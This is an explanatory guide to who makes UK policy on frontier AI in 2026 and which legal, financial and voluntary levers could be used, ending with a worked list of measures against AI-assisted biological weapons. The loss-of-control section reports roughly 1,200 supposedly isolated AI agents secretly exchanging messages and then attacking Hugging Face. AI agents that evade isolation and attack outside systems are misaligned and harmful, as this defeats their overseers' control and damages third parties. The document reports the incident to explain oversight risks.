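# UK policy on frontier AI: finding achievable changes and developing them for adoption

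## Who decides British policy on frontier AI

Ministers, officials, regulators and Parliament all make British policy on frontier AI, the most capable AI models. No single department is responsible for it, and no single law governs it. The Prime Minister can set its direction, but the Treasury controls the money, only Parliament can pass an Act, and most of the companies that build the models have their headquarters in other countries. When Andy Burnham took office in July 2026, he immediately abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which had run AI policy since 2023. By early December, three departments shared DSIT's AI and digital work, and Burnham had announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he would chair.

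### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems built on them. A model that counts as frontier now may be ordinary within a year, so a rule that defines the term by a fixed model size or test score will need regular revision.

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions with tools or on computer networks, with little human direction, whereas a chatbot mostly answers questions. In *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, a blog post for the data protection regulator, Malcolm (2026) gives the example of an agent that opens a user's contacts to send invitations to an event.

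An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can then copy and run it, and nobody can undo the release. A frontier model can also be open-weight, because "frontier" refers to how capable a model is, not how it is released. Journalists sometimes treat the two terms as opposites, as The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* does in passing.

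Loss of control means that the people responsible for an AI system can no longer direct, limit or stop what it does. A legal commentary on Mondaq describes an episode from July 2026 that shows why officials worry about it. Around 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged 70,000 messages and files over several days without being noticed, and 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People regained control, so the episode is better evidence of how oversight can lapse than of a permanent loss of control.

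### The Prime Minister and the centre of government

A British prime minister decides who holds each ministerial post, which departments exist and which subjects get attention at the top of government. Burnham used all these powers in his first week. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), published on 22 July, set out a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which houses No 10 and the core of the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the rest of government. Markson (2026) reported in *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet* that the Cabinet Secretary, Britain's most senior civil servant, would run it. DSIT's work on AI strategy and public-sector AI adoption moved to the Cabinet Office, as did the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models.

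The new office also holds an AI Taskforce. According to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), Lord Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser and science minister, chairs the Taskforce and reports directly to the Prime Minister. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, "will lead" it. The Taskforce itself reports to Narayan and the Cabinet Secretary, so it has at least two routes to Burnham. Its stated remit is to transform public services and unlock growth, and the announcement mentions AISI only as a body moving into the same office. The Taskforce may therefore not be the right place to take a proposal about dangerous capabilities.

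The AI Cabinet Committee is newer still, announced by Burnham to MPs on 30 November. The Cabinet Office's *List of Cabinet Committees* explains that cabinet committees are groups of ministers whose collective decisions bind the whole government, and that the Prime Minister decides who sits on them and what they consider. A committee is therefore the place to settle a dispute between, say, a department that wants investment from AI companies and one that wants stricter rules for them. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) gives the AI committee's purpose as unlocking the opportunities of AI while managing it safely, so ministers will argue over growth and caution within the committee.

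The public list of Cabinet committees was last updated on 23 September, before the AI committee was announced, so it does not give the committee's members. They may include junior ministers, since some sit on Cabinet committees, according to the Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Whitehall works. A prime minister has chaired a technology committee before. The *List of Cabinet Committees and their membership* of May 2026, from the last months of Sir Keir Starmer's government, includes a Digital and Technology Committee chaired by Starmer. Until the AI committee decides something, its existence is little more than a sign of attention to AI.

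A prime minister's attention to AI can change quickly. Burnham told MPs that he "had to be persuaded" to bring an AI minister into Cabinet and was now extremely relieved to have done so, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. The Week's round-up of commentary describes AI as "largely peripheral" for him in July. By its account, that changed in late November because of a cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which Burnham said AI tools had enabled, and a letter from AISI's directors. The directors told him that they believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The speed of this change is encouraging for anyone with a proposal ready, but a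 different crisis could displace AI just as quickly.

### The departments that inherited DSIT's work

The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has been a joint minister in the Cabinet Office and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (DBIST or BIST) since 20 July 2026, according to the government's page, *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP*. His Cabinet Office role covers AISI. Press accounts of where he works differed. Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed* placed him in the Cabinet Office but left out DBIST.

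| Work | Department | Ministers |
|---|---|---|
| AI strategy, AISI, the AI Taskforce, public-sector use of AI | Cabinet Office | Louise Haigh; Kanishka Narayan |
| AI policy, Sovereign AI (investment in British AI firms), AI Growth Zones, research computing, semiconductors | Business, Innovation, Science and Trade | Jonathan Reynolds; Kanishka Narayan |
| National security screening of investments | Business, Innovation, Science and Trade | Jonathan Reynolds |
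| Online safety, telecoms, digital identity, the Government Digital Service | Digital, Culture, Media and Sport | Ian Murray, among others |

Responsibility is split between "AI strategy" in the Cabinet Office and "AI policy" in the business department, and neither phrase makes clear who would write a law on frontier models. Verdict's *The fall of DSIT*, a trade press account, says that AI regulation went to the business department. The minister's official list of duties is consistent with this but doesn't confirm it. Narayan works in both departments, which helps, but he has two sets of officials and two senior ministers above him. *The Rt Hon Louise Haigh MP*, an official page, lists Haigh as First Secretary of State and Minister for the Cabinet Office, and *Ministerial Appointments* (2026) lists Reynolds as Secretary of State for the business department. An outside proposer would do well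 to ask both teams early which of them would write the law.

Mondaq's commentary places the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would toughen security rules for essential services, with another department, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. The Record's *Andy Burnham signals continuity on UK cyber policy* reported in July that Liz Lloyd, the cyber security minister under Starmer, had taken a post there and kept a second one in the business department. A proposal about AI agents that attack computer networks could therefore involve all three departments in the table, and possibly the Treasury and the intelligence agencies too.

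Acts of Parliament give powers to ministers, so when departments change, the government may have to transfer those powers by formal order. It did so after Rishi Sunak created DSIT in February 2023, but *The Secretaries of State for Energy Security and Net Zero* (2023; title shortened), which covers the National Security and Investment Act, did not come into force until 3 May. Anyone drafting a proposal around an existing power should check which minister legally holds it now, rather than rely on an organisation chart. Official pages can also be out of date. On 30 November, the footer of AISI's website still described the institute as part of DSIT, four months after the department was abolished.

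The case for the reorganisation, as Verdict sets it out, is that science and technology gain from a large department with a powerful minister who can win budget battles, while AI gets a place beside the Prime Minister. But Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* cites an Institute for Government estimate that each new department costs at least £15 million at the outset, with lost productivity costing far more. Matt Clifford, a former government adviser on AI, called the decision "a big mistake". Ian Hogarth, who chairs AISI, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random. His warning deserves the most weight, since AISI depends on technical staff whom the companies also want to hire. For people proposing policy, the reorganisation also means that the official who understood an idea in June may have a different job or employer by December.

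### The Treasury and the National Cyber Security Centre

The Treasury, under the Chancellor, John Healey, decides how much each department may spend. It sets budgets for several years at a time in spending reviews, adjusts them in the annual Budget, and must approve spending that is unusually large, novel or contentious. It seldom comes up with AI policy, but it can stop or shrink nearly any policy that costs money. It also has a say in policy well before any money is spent. On the May 2026 list, every Cabinet committee with a fixed membership included either the Chancellor or the Chief Secretary to the Treasury, the minister who handles departmental spending. That is probably still the case, although the names have changed since.

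10 Downing Street says the government put another £500 million in the autumn Budget towards AI-powered cyber defences, frontier AI testing, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the last spending review. The £500 million covers all three, so it does not show how much will pay for testing models.

The National Cyber Security Centre is the part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, that defends the country's computer networks. It gives technical advice, helps victims of serious attacks and collects reports of them. It does not make law or fine companies, and the minister who answers for GCHQ is the Foreign Secretary, Ed Miliband, not Narayan. Its influence comes from its knowledge of cyber attacks. Burnham told MPs that the centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, and this claim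 was an important part of his argument for acting now. If the centre's experts think that a proposal is based on a misunderstanding of the threat, they will tell ministers.

### Ministers, special advisers and civil servants

Three kinds of people handle a proposal inside a department. Ministers are politicians, nearly all of them MPs or members of the Lords, who take the decisions and answer for them in Parliament. Civil servants are permanent and politically impartial. They draft and cost the options, consult other departments and carry out the minister's decision. Special advisers are political appointees who serve a particular minister and normally leave when that minister does. They may not authorise public spending or manage permanent civil servants.

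A civil servant can tell an outsider that their idea duplicates existing work or needs a power that does not exist, and can put a good idea into the papers that reach the minister. A special adviser knows what the minister cares about this month and whether an idea would embarrass the party. Only the minister can approve the idea. Campaigners tend to focus on the minister, but a minister who likes an idea will normally send it straight to officials for advice, and if they have never seen it before, they may well advise waiting.

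The most senior official in each department is its accounting officer, who answers personally to Parliament for how the department spends its money and can ask a minister for a written instruction before spending on something that looks like poor value. Ministers dislike giving these instructions because they become public. A proposal without a credible costing is hard for the accounting officer to defend and will probably stall at this point.

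Few ministers are well informed about AI. Andrew McDonald of Politico, quoted in The Week, jokingly called Narayan the government's "highest-profile (only?) AI-understander". This is a weakness because much of the present effort depends on one minister of state, and reshuffles are frequent.

### AISI and the regulators

AISI is a research organisation inside government. Its staff test advanced models, study their risks and brief ministers, and its November letter shows how far that advice can reach. It is not a regulator, so it cannot license a model, fine a developer or order a company to delay a release. Its access to unreleased models depends on developers' agreement. When Burnham wanted the companies' models independently evaluated, he offered the companies AISI's help and asked them to be transparent. In 2024 ministers promised a bill on the most powerful models, and members of the Lords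 have since tried to give AISI statutory powers by amending the cyber bill.

The bodies that can punish companies are older and have wider responsibilities. Each regulator applies its existing laws to AI within its own field. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act against services that carry illegal or harmful material, including some that AI generates. The Information Commissioner's Office enforces data protection law. The Competition and Markets Authority deals with monopoly power and unfair treatment of consumers, and the Financial Conduct Authority regulates the conduct of banks, insurers and investment firms, whether or not they use AI.

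The data protection regulator's treatment of AI agents is an example of this method. It has no statute on agents to enforce, so it starts from existing law. Malcolm expects firms to build privacy into agents from the outset and to be able to show that they comply. He concedes that agents raise new questions, such as how permissions to see data may shift while an agent works. The regulator has called for evidence and plans to issue guidance in spring 2027. Meanwhile, it talks to firms that launch these products and promises to act against those that rush to market without proper controls. This is quicker than waiting for an Act, but products are still arriving before the guidance.

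These four regulators coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which has no legal powers of its own. The forum has written to ministers saying that organisations should approach the relevant regulators early and show that they meet their obligations before a product launches. The data protection and competition regulators have issued joint advice to people thinking of using an AI agent.

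Supporters of the sectoral approach point out that a financial regulator understands banks better than any new AI authority would. But the approach leaves gaps between sectors. Nobody in the forum is responsible for assessing whether a general-purpose model is too dangerous to train or release, before it is used in any sector. Lord Holmes proposed a single AI regulator in a private member's bill, and Lord Birt has proposed an Office for Cyber Resilience, arguing that the cyber bill covers too little of the economy. The government was rejecting the single-regulator model when Mondaq's commentary appeared.

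### What Parliament can and cannot do

A government with a majority in the House of Commons normally wins votes there. It also controls most of the timetable, so a bill from an individual member, like Lord Holmes's, rarely becomes law without ministers' help. But if enough of the government's own MPs threaten to rebel, ministers often concede something before the vote to avoid defeat.

No party has a majority in the House of Lords, and governments regularly lose votes there. Peers can amend a bill and send it back, and several of them have technical knowledge that the Commons lacks. But the Commons can overturn their amendments, and the Parliament Acts let it pass most bills without the Lords' consent after a delay of about a year. The Lords are most effective when they make ministers explain themselves or offer improvements that ministers can accept without embarrassment. Mondaq counts 64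 government amendments to the cyber bill, and 48 from Lord Holmes alone.

Select committees are cross-party groups of MPs or peers that take evidence and make recommendations. Most Commons committees follow a particular department, while those in the Lords tend to follow subjects. By custom the government replies to their reports within about two months. It can reject every recommendation, but committees can still put ministers on the record. The Commons Business and Trade Committee's *Letter to the Secretary of State* (2026), about the loss of DSIT and the other changes, has the same date as the Cabinet Office's own account of them. The Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the other committees, questions the Prime Minister directly, and Burnham chose to announce the AI Cabinet Committee at his first appearance before it. Outsiders can rarely question a prime minister themselves, but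 it is much easier for them to suggest a good question to a committee chair.

### Where the developers are

Few frontier models are developed in Britain. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI are based in the United States, and most of their closest rivals are Chinese. The main exception is Google DeepMind, which is based in London but owned by an American company, Alphabet. Several other laboratories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have offices in London.

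Parliament can make rules for companies that have staff in Britain or sell to British customers, and companies that want to keep those staff or customers have reason to obey. It has far less power over a model trained in California and not sold in Britain, and almost none over an open-weight model that a Chinese laboratory has already published. Burnham's actions in late November reflect these limits. He phoned or arranged to phone the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, asked for openness, and looked to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 for anything firmer. Domestic proposals therefore work best when they rely on something Britain controls, such as its testing institute, its public purchasing or the security of its networks.

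### One decision from start to finish

Suppose AISI wants another £20 million a year to test AI agents. This example is invented, but it follows the usual route. The official in charge of the work writes a submission, a paper of a few pages that sets out the problem, the options, the cost and a recommendation. Finance officials and lawyers comment on it, and a special adviser may add a note about the politics. Narayan picks an option. The Cabinet Office has no spare £20 million, so Haigh, as its senior minister, backs a bid to the Treasury. Treasury officials ask what AISI could stop doing instead, and after some weeks the Chief Secretary agrees to £12 million from April. The Cabinet Office then includes the sum in its Estimate, the request for money that every department puts to the Commons each year, and MPs approve it, almost certainly unchanged. The Lords has no say over the amount. If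 the plan had also required developers to hand over their models for testing, Narayan would have needed a new legal power, probably in a bill, and the ministers who plan the legislative programme would have had to include it.

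## The legal powers, money and agreements government can use

A policy lever is something government can use to bring about change, such as a statute, a budget, a purchasing rule or an agreement. Ministers have many, but Parliament wrote most of the existing laws for other problems, such as hacked power stations, hostile takeovers or illegal online posts. None of the seven statutes discussed below lets a minister hold back a frontier model just because tests suggest it is dangerous. But several can deal with part of the problem, and a proposal that uses an existing power may take effect years sooner than one that needs a new law.

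Ministers can also pay for testing or cyber defences once Parliament has voted the money. Treaties bind states rather than companies. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that Burnham wants a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's G20 presidency, but the compact is still a proposal.

### New Acts and amendments to bills

An Act of Parliament (primary legislation) can create an offence, set up a regulator or impose duties on a company in California. It is also the slowest option. The government announced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in the King's Speech of July 2024, and DSIT's *Cyber Security and Resilience Policy Statement* (2025) described its measures the following April. According to the bill's official page, UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025), ministers introduced it on 12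 November 2025 and it left the Commons on 16 June 2026. Parliament was still considering it on 30 November, 28 months after the announcement. After an Act passes, ministers and regulators still have to write the detailed rules. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported in July that the plan for implementing this one ran into 2029.

Amending a bill already before Parliament is much quicker. Any MP or peer can propose an amendment that fits the bill's subject, though a minister's is far more likely to succeed. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told MPs on 12 October that the government was considering how the cyber bill could cover AI risks. Ministers tabled a clause on AI agents within a fortnight, and MPs debated the bill on 24 November, according to Miller's *Cyber security*, an opinion piece by a supplier of AI monitoring. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers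 over foreign AI firms*, objected that the clause arrived so late that Parliament would have only one real chance to examine it. MPs did get a later debate, but her complaint is still reasonable because most of the bill's scrutiny took place before the clause existed.

### Secondary legislation

Secondary legislation consists of legally binding rules that ministers make under a power in an Act. Under the negative procedure, the rules stand unless either House objects. Under the affirmative procedure, both Houses must approve them. MPs and peers can't normally amend the text under either procedure, so anyone who wants to change it has to persuade officials before the minister lays it before Parliament.

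The rules on which company takeovers must be notified to government followed a typical timetable. Parliament passed the parent Act in April 2021. Ministers then laid the *National Security and Investment Act 2021 (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities)* regulations for approval by both Houses, and the regulations came into force on 4 January 2022. The cyber bill has a similar procedure. According to the UK government, a minister must consult and then obtain the approval of both Houses before bringing new services under the cyber rules.

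A minister can use a power only for what the Act that grants it covers. The Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 lets ministers make safety rules for products, but it defines a product as a "tangible item". Ministers could use it to set rules for a household robot that runs a frontier model, but not for the same model when people use it through a website.

Parliament can give ministers a wider power, but then nobody knows how they will use it. In March 2026 the Lords backed a government amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let a minister rewrite the Online Safety Act by regulations to reduce harm from illegal AI-generated content. De Wolfe reports in *Lords vote will make it illegal to supply AI chatbots* that the Home Office minister said AI was changing too quickly for a narrower power. The crossbench peer Baroness Kidron replied that the amendment "creates powers, but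 offers no promise of protection". Both were right. Anyone hoping to rely on such a power should check its final wording, and will still have to persuade a minister to use it.

### Regulators and the laws they already enforce

Regulators such as the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can issue guidance without asking Parliament. In May 2026, *The Bank, FCA and HM Treasury joint statement on Frontier AI models* told financial firms to prepare for faster attacks and to manage the AI risks that come from their suppliers. Six months later, the financial regulators began consulting on fuller guidance. A&O Shearman's *Proposed Financial Services Cyber And AI Guidance* (2026) notes that this guidance would create no new rules and would not apply to British branches of overseas firms. Guidance of this kind changes how banks use AI and defend against it, but it affects AI developers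 only through their contracts with banks.

The regulator can take enforcement action only if a company has broken a legal duty. The *Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018*, which the cyber bill would update, cover operators of essential services, such as energy and water, and three kinds of digital service: online marketplaces, search engines and cloud computing. It is unclear whether access to an AI model counts as any of these. In an amendment published by UK Parliament, Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the bill's definition to find out whether it already included generative AI.

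Even if it were, the duty would be of limited use. *The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018* require a digital provider to manage risks to the network and information systems "on which it relies" to provide its service. That could make a developer protect its servers from thieves, but not test whether its model can help someone make a weapon. The regulations also define an incident as an event with an "actual adverse effect" on security, which excludes near misses.

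The Online Safety Act 2023 has greater reach but deals with a different problem. Ofcom can fine a service up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, for failing to deal with illegal content. The main duties fall on search services and services where users can encounter one another's content. In January 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into X after people used its Grok chatbot to make sexualised images of real people. Ofcom soon said it could not investigate the separate Grok service on the same basis, because the Act did not cover every chatbot. The Act is even less relevant to a model's ability to hack a hospital, unless the model also produces illegal content on a service the Act covers.

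### Public purchasing

Government can refuse to buy a model unless the seller accepts certain terms. Under the Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025, public bodies can ask bidders for safety evidence, write reporting duties into contracts and exclude a supplier that threatens national security. A minister can also encourage many public bodies to make the same request. In March 2024, for example, a Cabinet Office note suggested asking bidders to disclose their use of AI.

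Under the Act, the criteria for choosing a winner must "relate to the subject-matter of the contract". A department buying a coding assistant can ask how its maker tested the underlying model, but it would have trouble justifying a demand to inspect the rest of the maker's laboratory. It also cannot treat American suppliers protected by a trade agreement worse than British ones. The cyber bill might extend this kind of control to private contracts. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* quotes Lord Holmes as saying that government amendments could force companies to send technology contracts to the Cabinet Office for security clearance before signing.

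### Investment screening and export control

The *National Security and Investment Act 2021* lets ministers examine a deal that gives someone control of a company or asset if it may put national security at risk. They can clear the deal, attach conditions, block it or unwind it, according to the UK government's *National Security and Investment Act guidance on acquisitions* (2023). HCR Law's *National Security Investment Act flowchart* (2024) lists AI among 17 areas in which buyers must notify government of certain deals. That duty applies only if the company being bought carries out the listed activity in the United Kingdom.

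Ministers can also review deals outside those areas. The Act covers a foreign company if it "carries on activities in the United Kingdom" or supplies goods or services to people here, and it lists algorithms, source code and software as examples of assets. It can apply to licensing deals as well as takeovers. In July 2022 the government stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Beijing company. If a foreign buyer wanted a London AI laboratory, ministers could perhaps make continued AISI testing a condition of the sale. But the Act gives them no power over a developer that trains or releases a model without selling control of anything.

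The Export Control Act 2002 covers goods and technology leaving the UK, and some trade by British people abroad. In March 2024 ministers added certain quantum computing and advanced chip technologies to the control lists, with effect from 1 April. They could try to add the trained parameters of specified AI models, which might stop a company in London from sending them privately to a foreign customer. Publication is harder to control, because the Act protects "the making of information generally available to the public" unless restricting it is necessary. Sending a model from a server in California to another country isn't a British export.

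### Emergency powers

Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make emergency regulations with nearly the same force as an Act. An emergency, such as an event that threatens "serious damage to human welfare", must have happened, be happening or be "about to occur". Ministers must also show that the need is urgent and that other laws would be too slow or too weak. If AI agents running in a British data centre were disrupting the electricity supply, ministers could probably order the centre's operator to shut them down. A test result suggesting that next year's model might cause such disruption would almost certainly not meet the Act's conditions.

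No government used these powers in the Act's first twenty years, even during the Covid pandemic. In March 2020 ministers chose instead to put a new Coronavirus Act through Parliament, which took six days. Some MPs want a power designed for AI. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* describes an amendment to the cyber bill that would let ministers shut down data centres in an AI emergency. The government had not endorsed it. The bill, as UK Parliament published it in November 2025, would let ministers direct regulated bodies, backed by inspections and penalties, and included a separate power to direct the regulators.

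### Voluntary agreements

The main example is AISI's access to unreleased models. Narayan told MPs that ministers had spent weeks working with the laboratories and the US government, at a gathering of developers in Scotland and at the United Nations in New York, to "retain access" for AISI. He also said AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Legislation could not have secured that access as quickly. But "retain" suggests that ministers thought they might lose it, and the US government's involvement suggests that a company's consent may not always be enough.

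### The levers compared

The times below run from a firm decision to act, except for the new Act, where they include the wait for a place in Parliament's timetable. They are rough estimates based on the examples given.

| Lever | Who signs or decides | Approval needed | Usual time, with an example | How to reverse it | Does it bind a developer with no British establishment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
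| New Act | Ministers introduce it; the King assents | Both Houses | Two years or more; cyber bill, announced July 2024, unfinished November 2026 | Another Act | Yes, if the Act so provides, but enforcement is difficult |
| Amendment to a current bill | A minister, MP or peer proposes it | Both Houses must agree the text | Weeks or months; AI agent clause, proposed October 2026, still before Parliament in late November | Another Act, once passed | As for a new Act |
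| Secondary legislation | The responsible minister | Varies; both Houses under the affirmative procedure | Six to 18 months; takeover rules, April 2021 to January 2022 | New regulations | Only if the parent Act allows it |
| Regulator's guidance or enforcement | The regulator | Usually none from Parliament | About a year for guidance; AI agent guidance, under way in 2026, due spring 2027 | Guidance easily; penalties on appeal | Guidance rarely; enforcement if the statute covers the service |
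| Purchasing condition | The public buyer; Cabinet Office ministers set general policy | Internal approval, and the Treasury's for some large contracts | Weeks for a policy note, months for a contract; AI disclosure note, March 2024 | Change the policy or the next contract | Yes, if it signs the contract |
| Investment screening | The responsible minister: the business secretary in 2022, a Cabinet Office minister from 2023, and the business secretary again after the 2026 reorganisation | None from Parliament | Up to six months; Nexperia's purchase of a Welsh chip factory, examined May 2022, sale ordered November | The minister can vary the order; courts can overturn it | Sometimes, if it has British customers and someone is acquiring control |
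| Export control | The responsible minister | Usually the negative procedure | Weeks once drafted; chip and quantum controls, March to April 2024 | A new order | Generally no |
| Emergency regulations | The King on ministers' advice, or a senior minister | Both Houses within seven days | Hours or days; no use in the first 20 years | They lapse after 30 days at most, though ministers can make new ones | Not in practice |
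| Voluntary agreement | A minister or AISI, and the company | None | Weeks; AISI access, autumn 2026 | Either side can leave | Only with its consent |

Measures that ministers can take quickly are mostly easy to undo, so people seeking a permanent change may not get one from a minister's quick agreement. A Budget or a reshuffle can end a voluntary scheme, but a new government would need parliamentary time to abolish a statutory duty.

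### How British law reaches foreign developers

Parliament can make laws about conduct anywhere in the world, but getting a foreign company to obey them is difficult. The most useful starting point is the company's British customers. The Online Safety Act applies to a covered service with "a significant number of United Kingdom users", wherever its owner is based. Stuart Harvey, a software company's chief executive, told ITPro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the UK, which would apply the same principle to AI developers.

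The companies can respond by selling less in Britain. Smith cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain and 11 per cent in the European Union. She blames regulatory friction. The figures alone don't show how many delays regulation caused, but ministers will want an answer to her point, because British firms also need the newest models to defend their networks.

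The state can enforce a law more easily against a company with staff and offices in Britain, because investigators can visit its premises and courts can order people in Britain to produce documents. Google DeepMind is therefore much more exposed to a British law than a company with a small sales team in London, and less able to move. A very demanding law could still discourage American laboratories from expanding in the UK.

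Government could also reach AI developers through the regulated services that use their models. Under the cyber bill, regulators could designate a supplier as critical if disruption to its systems could have a substantial effect on the economy or society. DAC Beachcroft, a law firm, explains that this can include supplies from outside the UK. Smith argues that the developer of a model used by an energy company, even an open-weight one, might become a critical supplier. That is plausible if the developer runs the model for the energy company and can affect its service, but it makes less sense if the developer published the model's parameters and has no contract with the company. In the latter case, the regulator would do better to tell the energy company which models it may safely use.

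British law has least effect on what happens in foreign laboratories, so a developer worried about British rules on training can train its models abroad. Narayan claimed in the autumn that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), the lawyer John Buyers calls this an overstatement, since a developer that trains on unlicensed work usually risks a civil claim rather than prosecution. The article also reports that Getty Images, a picture agency, dropped its claim over the training of Stability AI's image model because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK.

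Penalties are also hard to collect abroad. In October 2025 Ofcom fined 4chan, an American message board, £20,000 under the Online Safety Act. 4chan, which had already sued Ofcom in an American court, refused to pay. Ofcom can ask a British court to make other companies cut off a service that breaks the Act, but users can get round a block. Blocking a developer's website would not affect copies of an open-weight model already on British computers.

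### One aim pursued in three ways

Suppose the aim is for developers to tell government about dangerous capabilities before release. Someone first has to decide which capabilities count, how strong the evidence must be and whether "release" includes a trial with a few customers. For example, developers might have to report serious cyber-attack or weapons capabilities found in their own tests before anyone outside the company uses the model. This duty would differ depending on whether government used legal powers, money or an agreement to establish it.

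**Voluntary agreement.** AISI and a developer could sign a short agreement in which the developer promises to report such a result at least 14 days before release. It could take effect within weeks, cover a company with no British office and let the two sides revise the tests as models improve. The developer might also share details that it would withhold from a regulator that could fine it. But the companies whose reports government most needs may well be the least willing to sign. A company that did sign could still give two days' notice if it were in a hurry, or leave the scheme, and AISI would have no legal way to make it report.

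**Purchasing condition.** The Cabinet Office could put the promise into contracts for frontier AI, and a supplier that broke it could lose the contract or owe damages. This needs no new Act and applies equally to American and British suppliers. It wouldn't cover developers that don't sell to the public sector. Many departments also buy models through cloud companies, so the reseller would have to obtain the same promise from the developer. The condition should relate to what government is buying, so it suits a new version of a department's coding assistant much better than an unrelated, unreleased model. The developer could release the unrelated model to everyone else without telling AISI.

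**Statute.** An Act could require every developer that offers a sufficiently capable model in Britain to report, and let a regulator demand records and impose fines. Companies that had refused to cooperate would have to comply or risk losing British business. Parliament could put the general duty in the Act and leave the list of capabilities to regulations. The *UK ASI Security Bill*, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, would similarly require ministers to make regulations listing several capabilities, including cyber attack and human manipulation, as signs that a system is approaching superintelligence. Regulations are easier to update than an Act, but changing them still takes much longer than changing an AISI agreement. A statute would also be hard to apply to a company that releases a model only abroad, or publishes its parameters before anyone in Britain knows the model exists.

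eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported in August that Britain had left open the possibility of a law on testing before release. A voluntary agreement is the sensible first step, provided that AISI records how often companies report, how much notice they give and who refuses. If the agreement works, officials will have tested definitions to put into contracts and perhaps a bill. If it doesn't, the record will help ministers explain to Parliament why they need a power to compel.

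## Building a list of possible policy changes

Officials need a policy change to be a specific proposal that a particular person can accept or refuse. It states who does what, under which power and by when. "Britain should stop AI from helping terrorists" is only an aim, because a minister can agree with it without doing anything.

Turning an aim into a list of decisions starts with describing how the harm would happen, event by event. The next step is to mark each point where a British body could prevent, detect or limit the harm, and to find out what the law and existing institutions already do there. The last step is to write each missing measure as a sentence stating who would do what, under which power and by what date. Checking the existing law takes the longest, and campaigners often skip it.

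### One risk worked through

One risk is that AI could help someone make a biological weapon. *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) reports that the head of MI5, Sir Ken McCallum, described in October how rogue actors were interested in using AI for this. Their interest doesn't show that they are able to do it, but it is reason enough to work through what might happen. Someone who wants to cause an outbreak could ask a model for advice and get round its safeguards, which are not infallible, as *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing, notes. They could then obtain materials, perhaps from ordinary commercial suppliers, produce the agent and release it. People would fall ill before anyone knew why.

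The law is strict about the later steps. The Biological Weapons Act 1974 makes it a crime to develop or produce a biological weapon, punishable by up to life imprisonment. Under the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, anyone who keeps listed pathogens must notify the government, and the police can demand better security. A new offence of making a biological weapon with AI would therefore add very little.

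The earlier steps are less well covered. AISI can test a model only if the developer agrees. The Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to withhold information that one knows or believes could help prevent an attack, but it doesn't oblige a developer to look for suspicious users. Government guidance of October 2024 asked suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen their orders and customers but did not require it. Five candidate changes, with illustrative dates, follow from these weaknesses and the need to spot an outbreak early.

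| Who | Does what | Under which power | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Signs agreements with willing developers to test each new frontier model for help with biological weapons before release | None needed | 31 March 2027 |
| Home Office | Agrees with developers on a police contact and a written threshold for reporting users | None needed; data protection law allows disclosures to prevent crime | 30 June 2027 |
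| UK Research and Innovation, which funds university research | Requires grant holders to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen | Its grant conditions | New grants from 1 October 2027 |
| Business secretary | Makes screening a legal duty for suppliers | Possibly the Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025; otherwise a new Act | Regulations before Parliament by December 2027 |
| Health secretary | Pays for more hospitals to use genetic tests that can detect an unfamiliar pathogen | The department's budget | 2027–28 financial year |

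Only the first two involve AI developers. The other three would help even if the attacker used an open-weight model from a Chinese laboratory that has had no contact with AISI. Someone who started by asking what to demand of AI companies would probably have missed these three.

Each row still needs checking. According to a government statement reported in *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* (Lloyd, 2026), AISI already tests some models early, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The first candidate is therefore worthwhile only if it makes that testing more regular or reliable. The 2025 Act covers tangible products, and DNA is tangible, but government lawyers would have to decide whether the Act covers this kind of danger. If it doesn't, the fourth candidate would take much longer.

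### Other people's lists

One person's list will have holes, so it is worth comparing it with what others have proposed, promised or already enacted.

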